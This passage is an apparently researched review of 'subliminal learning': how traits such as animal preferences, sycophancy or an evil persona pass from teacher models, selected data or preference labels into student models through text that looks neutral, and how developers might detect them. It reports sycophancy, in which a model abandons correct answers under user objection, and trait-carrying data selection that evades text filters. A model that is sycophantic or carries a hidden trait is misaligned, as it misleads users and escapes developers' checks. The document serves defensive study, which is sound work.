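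The table shows how many percentage points more often this student named the animal than a student trained on paraphrases from a teacher without the instruction.

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences hostile to the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | not tested |

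The student came to like dolphins almost as much after training on paraphrases of sentences calling them vicious bullies as it did after training on paraphrases about software or microscopes. Softened wording probably does not explain this, because a further check found it in under 0.5% of the hostile paraphrases. A scorer rating text for praise of dolphins would have given these paraphrases the lowest scores, so a tilt against such praise would have given them more weight.

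The study covers one model and one harmless kind of trait, and only two of the five animals showed a large effect. Gisler and colleagues' error margins include variation between test questions but not between training runs. No human checked the paraphrases.

### Other model families and training settings

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether shared weights are necessary. They trained many students on number lists and counted how often a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control student did. The first three rows are for Pythia models with 160 million parameters, and the last row pairs these with OLMo models, which are from a different family.

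| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer occurred in every condition more often than chance would explain, so it does not require shared weights, though they make it far stronger. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. When students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its number lists, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage.

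Results are also mixed on whether traits can pass between model families. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters passed some of that skill to a student from the same model through answers to ordinary instructions. The student's accuracy rose by 16.8 points, and by 32.5 points with a differently trained teacher. A student from another family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, by contrast, reports that positive feelings about Catholicism or Ronald Reagan passed between families through normal-looking text. Feng and colleagues note that later work attributes this to faint traces of the subject that survive filtering and that people and models can often identify. A good enough scorer might therefore catch some of these cross-family cases.

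Training settings also affect how strongly hidden traits transfer. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that restricts changes to the weights. Feng and colleagues showed that it also occurs without this restriction, given enough data. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher told to love cats, a fully fine-tuned student named cats 3% of the time, while one with the tightest restriction did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transmitted the preference strongly. Penalties on the size of the weight changes strengthened transfer too, so a developer who adds an L2 penalty to preserve the effect of a tilt could also strengthen a hidden trait. A small trial run may not reveal a trait that the model would acquire in the full run.

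### When the selection carries the trait

In all these experiments, a model with the trait wrote the data. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed that selecting from existing examples can also give a student model a trait. They used a language model's log-probabilities to score ordinary preference pairs for agreement with a target behaviour, then kept the highest-scoring pairs. The original data contained no Spanish, but a student trained on one selection answered in Spanish. Other selections produced a love of an animal or the persona of an evil ruler, and the effects transferred to other model families.

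Their explanation is that a model's log-probabilities are approximately linear. Each example and each behaviour corresponds to a vector, and the dot product of the two measures how far the example pushes a model towards the behaviour. Most examples are unrelated to the behaviour but still push the model slightly towards or away from it. Suppose these pushes are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. Across 10,000 random examples they mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 1 in either direction. If 10,000 examples are chosen that all push the same way, the total is about 80, although no single example looks unusual. Lecture notes from MIT interpret such effects as amplifying tendencies already latent in the model.

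Exponential tilting is also a selection rule, so it can select for traits other than its stated criterion. A tilt shifts the average of any feature according to that feature's covariance with the score, including how strongly a document pushes the model towards a behaviour. Suppose a quality score has a correlation of 0.02 with the push towards flattery, and both are normally distributed. At τ = 1, the average push rises by 0.02 standard deviations, which nobody would notice by reading documents. Over a million documents, this adds up to 20,000 standard deviations, compared with about 1,650 from chance. Whether this changes behaviour depends on what else the model learns from the data. Aden-Ali and colleagues chose their scores to produce the trait, so their results do not show how often a score meant only to measure quality would do so by accident.

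A scorer can also pass on its own preferences through its ratings. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a student model with no special instruction wrote lists of numbers, and a copy of the same model, instructed to love an animal, supplied the preference labels. Training the student on these labels generally increased its preference for that animal, and training with the preferred and rejected lists swapped reduced it. In some cases a second round strengthened the effect. The labels were computed from the judge's internal probabilities and designed to reflect its bias, so the experiment shows that ratings can carry a preference but doesn't measure how much bias ordinary written verdicts pass on.

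### Sycophancy in a real training pipeline

Blank, Ying and colleagues (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026) found an unplanned case in the training of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it factual questions, objected to its correct answers and counted how often it switched to a wrong one. The rate rose from 12% to 32% when the model trained on preference pairs with DPO.

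The pairs contained no examples of a model giving in to a user's objections. Only 4% were conversations with more than one turn, and the preferred responses agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones. In about half of the data, though, a large Qwen model had written every preferred response and a small one had written every rejected response. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on that half alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time, and reversing the labels reduced this to 0.6%. The developers had used the large model's responses as examples of higher quality, but training on these pairs also passed on its sycophancy.

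Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the log ratio of their sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so other differences between large and small models may account for part of this. Supervised training on the preferred responses alone raised the student's sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, which suggests that methods with only positive weights are less vulnerable.

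Deleting the 60,000 worst examples left sycophancy unchanged, although the same method had removed 63% of a different unwanted behaviour. Random subsets of at least 75,000 pairs reproduced the full effect, so the signal seems to be spread thinly through the whole dataset.

### Tracing the trait to examples

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, regardless of what its text contains. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three gradient-based methods, including influence functions, on three models, with preferences for three animals per model. For a Qwen model and a preference for dogs, training on the top-ranked 30% of number lists reproduced the full effect, while training on the lowest-ranked lists left the preference below its original level. The same method worked less well for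 elephants. On an OLMo model, ranking whole lists was nearly useless except for dogs.

Masking individual tokens worked better than removing whole lists, probably because the signal is in a small share of tokens scattered across many lists. Influence functions were the most consistent of the three methods but usually did worse than a simpler comparison, which finds the positions where teachers with different favourite animals would write different tokens. That comparison requires access to the other teachers. Attribution also requires the developer to know which trait to look for.

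### Finding an unknown trait

Egan and colleagues remove that requirement. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and compare the resulting weight changes. The teacher's trait should change the weights in much the same way each time, whereas the skills each task needs should vary.

Suppose the average change is 1 in the trait's direction, with a variance of 0.01, and 5 in the direction of some skill, with a variance of 4. The skill dominates the average, but if the two vary independently, the method in effect divides each average by its variance. This gives 100 for the trait and 1.25 for the skill, so the combined direction lies almost entirely along the trait's direction. Amplifying this combined direction made models mention the hidden animal in answers to unrelated questions, revealing the trait without a test designed for it. Removing the right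 amount of it suppressed the preference for that animal with almost no loss of task performance.

The experiments used ten kinds of data from one 7-billion-parameter model, and every trait was an animal preference that the same prompt produced throughout. The method always returns some direction, even if there is no hidden trait, so somebody has to interpret the result. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a "weight lens" that needs only one trained model. It identified the trait from the weights of nearly every student tested.

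A developer can also look for a trait before training the student. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the system prompt under which the original model best predicts the dataset. If a prompted copy of that model generated the data, the teacher's own prompt gives the lowest expected loss, because it makes the KL divergence between the teacher's distribution and the model's zero. They first optimise a prompt made of numerical vectors, then have the model put it into words, and keep the sentences that give the lowest loss.

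The search recovered 20 prompts from number lists generated by teacher models that favoured cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and 18 named the right animal. Five established text-optimisation methods never named it, though an earlier method that also turns vectors into words did so 17 times. The search found the trait even in datasets that did not change the student. It also worked on preference pairs selected to instil sycophancy or misalignment, including with models unrelated to the one used to select them. On randomly chosen pairs, it almost always returned generic prompts.

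That comparison suggests checking a tilted dataset by running the search on both the tilted data and a random sample of the same size. A trait that the search finds only in the tilted data probably comes from the selection. However, the recovered prompts can contain invented details, and one prompt may capture only the dataset's most prominent effect. Hu and colleagues tested the method only on data they had built to carry a trait, so its value on an ordinary corpus is unknown.

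### Tracking where data came from

Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each piece of data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. They did not test this defence, but the OLMo 3 case supports it, because the teachers' measured sycophancy predicted the student's sycophancy much better than the text did.

Testing the teacher for a trait may not show how strongly the student will acquire it. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents expressing a love of bears. Moving those statements from the end of each document to the beginning left the teachers about equally biased but substantially reduced how much of that bias they passed on to students. The student may also acquire a related trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that another trait gained more than the teacher's own in 678 of 900 tests. For example,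 a teacher told to prefer emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. Tests of both teacher and student should therefore cover related traits.

Provenance records also let a developer see whether a tilt favours model-written text. Suppose such text makes up 5% of a corpus and scores 1.5 points higher than the rest because it is fluent and tidy. At τ = 1, its share of the training data rises to 19%. A developer can prevent this by fixing the share of each source, counting each model that wrote text as a separate source.

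### Which uses of tilting are exposed

Reward-weighted fine-tuning on another model's responses is the method most exposed to hidden traits, especially if teacher and student come from the same base model. The weights can favour correct or polite responses while every response carries the teacher's traits. Synthetic documents and machine rewrites carry the same risk, even when they are meant to teach good behaviour. Generating the text with a model from another family should usually reduce this risk. It protects less against biased selection, since the effects that Aden-Ali and colleagues produced transferred between families.

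Tilting human-written text is safer because no teacher model wrote it, but the selection can still pass on a trait. Feng and colleagues instilled a love of owls in a model by selecting preference pairs from Stack Exchange, a site where people answer each other's questions. Aden-Ali and colleagues expect selection to be less effective on ordinary supervised data, which is often less diverse than preference data. None of these experiments tilted a pretraining corpus. A recent web corpus may also contain unlabelled text written by models.
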